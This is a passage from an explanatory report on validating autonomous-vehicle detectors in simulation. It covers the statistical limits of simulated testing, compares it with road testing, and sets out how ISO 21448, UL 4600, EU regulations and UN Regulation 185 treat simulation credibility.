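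A failure that disproves a claim of perfection may still be very rare. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults would hardly make a system safer.

Passes also require more trust in the simulator than failures do. A tester can check a simulated failure by rebuilding one scene in reality, but thousands of passes are much harder to check. If nothing fails in simulation, the real failure rate for these scenes is the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality. To show by direct comparison that this share is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 real scenes without a failure, which is the work the simulation was meant to avoid.

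Zhao and colleagues propose a more modest check, which compares failure rates. They illustrate it with invented data on near misses and require 95% confidence that the real and simulated estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points:

| Simulation | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
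| Original simulator, more runs | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95% |

They then imagine 50,000 runs of the improved simulator, which narrow the simulated rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%. The real rate on the road could still fall well outside this range, because more runs reduce only the sampling error and leave any bias in the simulator unchanged. With the accepted tolerance of 2 percentage points, the real rate could be from about 0.7% to 5%.

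The check is even less informative for rare failures. If none of the 500 road scenarios had produced a near miss, the data would have ruled out only rates above 0.6%, so both an accurate simulator and one that is too easy could pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development. The failures can also differ even when the rates match, as the paired images showed.

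### Whether road driving would do better

Defenders of simulation can reply that no practical amount of road testing covers rare events either. The US has roughly one road death per 130 million kilometres. At that rate, the zero-failure bound requires about 400 million kilometres without a death. A large commercial fleet can cover that distance, but by then the cars are already in public use.

Road driving does have two advantages that a scenario program lacks. It meets conditions in their real proportions, and it includes situations that nobody thought to put into a program. Which method is better at finding a particular fault depends on where the fault lies. Zhao and colleagues show this with formulas, and the numbers here are invented to fit them. Suppose that a fault affects 0.1% of real scenes and the tester has 1,000 tests, either drawn at random from real driving or divided equally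 among 20 kinds of scenario:

| Where the fault occurs | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that equal division misses it |
|---|---|---|
| In 10% of scenes of a rare kind (1% of driving) | 37% | 0.5% |
| In 0.2% of scenes of a common kind (50% of driving) | 37% | 90% |

Equal division gives the rare and common kinds 50 tests each, whereas random driving would give the rare kind about 10 and the common kind about 500.

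The reply therefore supports simulating rare conditions that the tester already knows about, but it doesn't help with unknown ones. Guidance from the University of York makes the same distinction and concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Testers can also combine road data with simulation results. If road data show that a car meets a half-hidden stop sign in fog once every 10,000 kilometres, and the detector misses 5% of such signs in a trustworthy simulation, the estimate is one miss per 200,000 kilometres. An error in either number carries over directly to the estimate.

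### What standards and regulators require

Standards and regulations treat simulation as one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. A detector's pass rate could support one claim in that argument but would not be enough to get a vehicle approved.

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets a pass rate that a detector has to reach. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and detector fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Salako and Muhammad summarise it as calling for verification and validation of functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and for further measures once they are in operation. The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human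 supervision. The simulation company Ansys says in *UL4600 Making the Case* that developers can define their simulations in whatever way suits the design.

EU law is more specific about the simulator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles and devotes a part of its third annex to the credibility of simulation tools. Before simulated results can support an approval, the manufacturer has to:

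- state what the simulation is for, along with its assumptions and known limitations
- compare it with real data in scenarios that cover as much of the ODD as possible, using measures such as the detection rate
- justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins to match
- keep every version of the software that produced data for certification.

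The assessment defines the uses for which the simulation counts as evidence, and the approval authority may run its own physical tests. The regulation sets no general threshold for agreement with reality, so the manufacturer proposes one. It also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools perform the same way in other scenarios, but gives no method for showing this. Showing this is the hardest part for camera images, where a simulator may be accurate by day but exaggerate the effect of darkness. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking and left these requirements unchanged.

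The United Nations has moved similar requirements from guidelines to binding rules. A draft listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) turned the UN's safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Known as Regulation 185, it includes requirements for validated virtual test environments and takes effect in January 2027.

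Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main passages on test coverage. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios and which metrics and targets they use to decide that coverage of the ODD is reasonable. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, adds that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The quoted passages don't support this, because assessors also consider real-world tests. Nor do the passages answer Zhao and colleagues' objection that a manufacturer can reach a coverage target without knowing the remaining risk.

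A companion document, the global technical regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's approval system. The draft regulation requires manufacturers to document numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by the simulator company rFpro. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it.

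According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring. EU law also requires monitoring after approval, and the manufacturer must show every year that the system's safety performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before its release. Monitoring data can reveal wrong weights, missing situations and simulator errors, but only after the vehicles are on the road.
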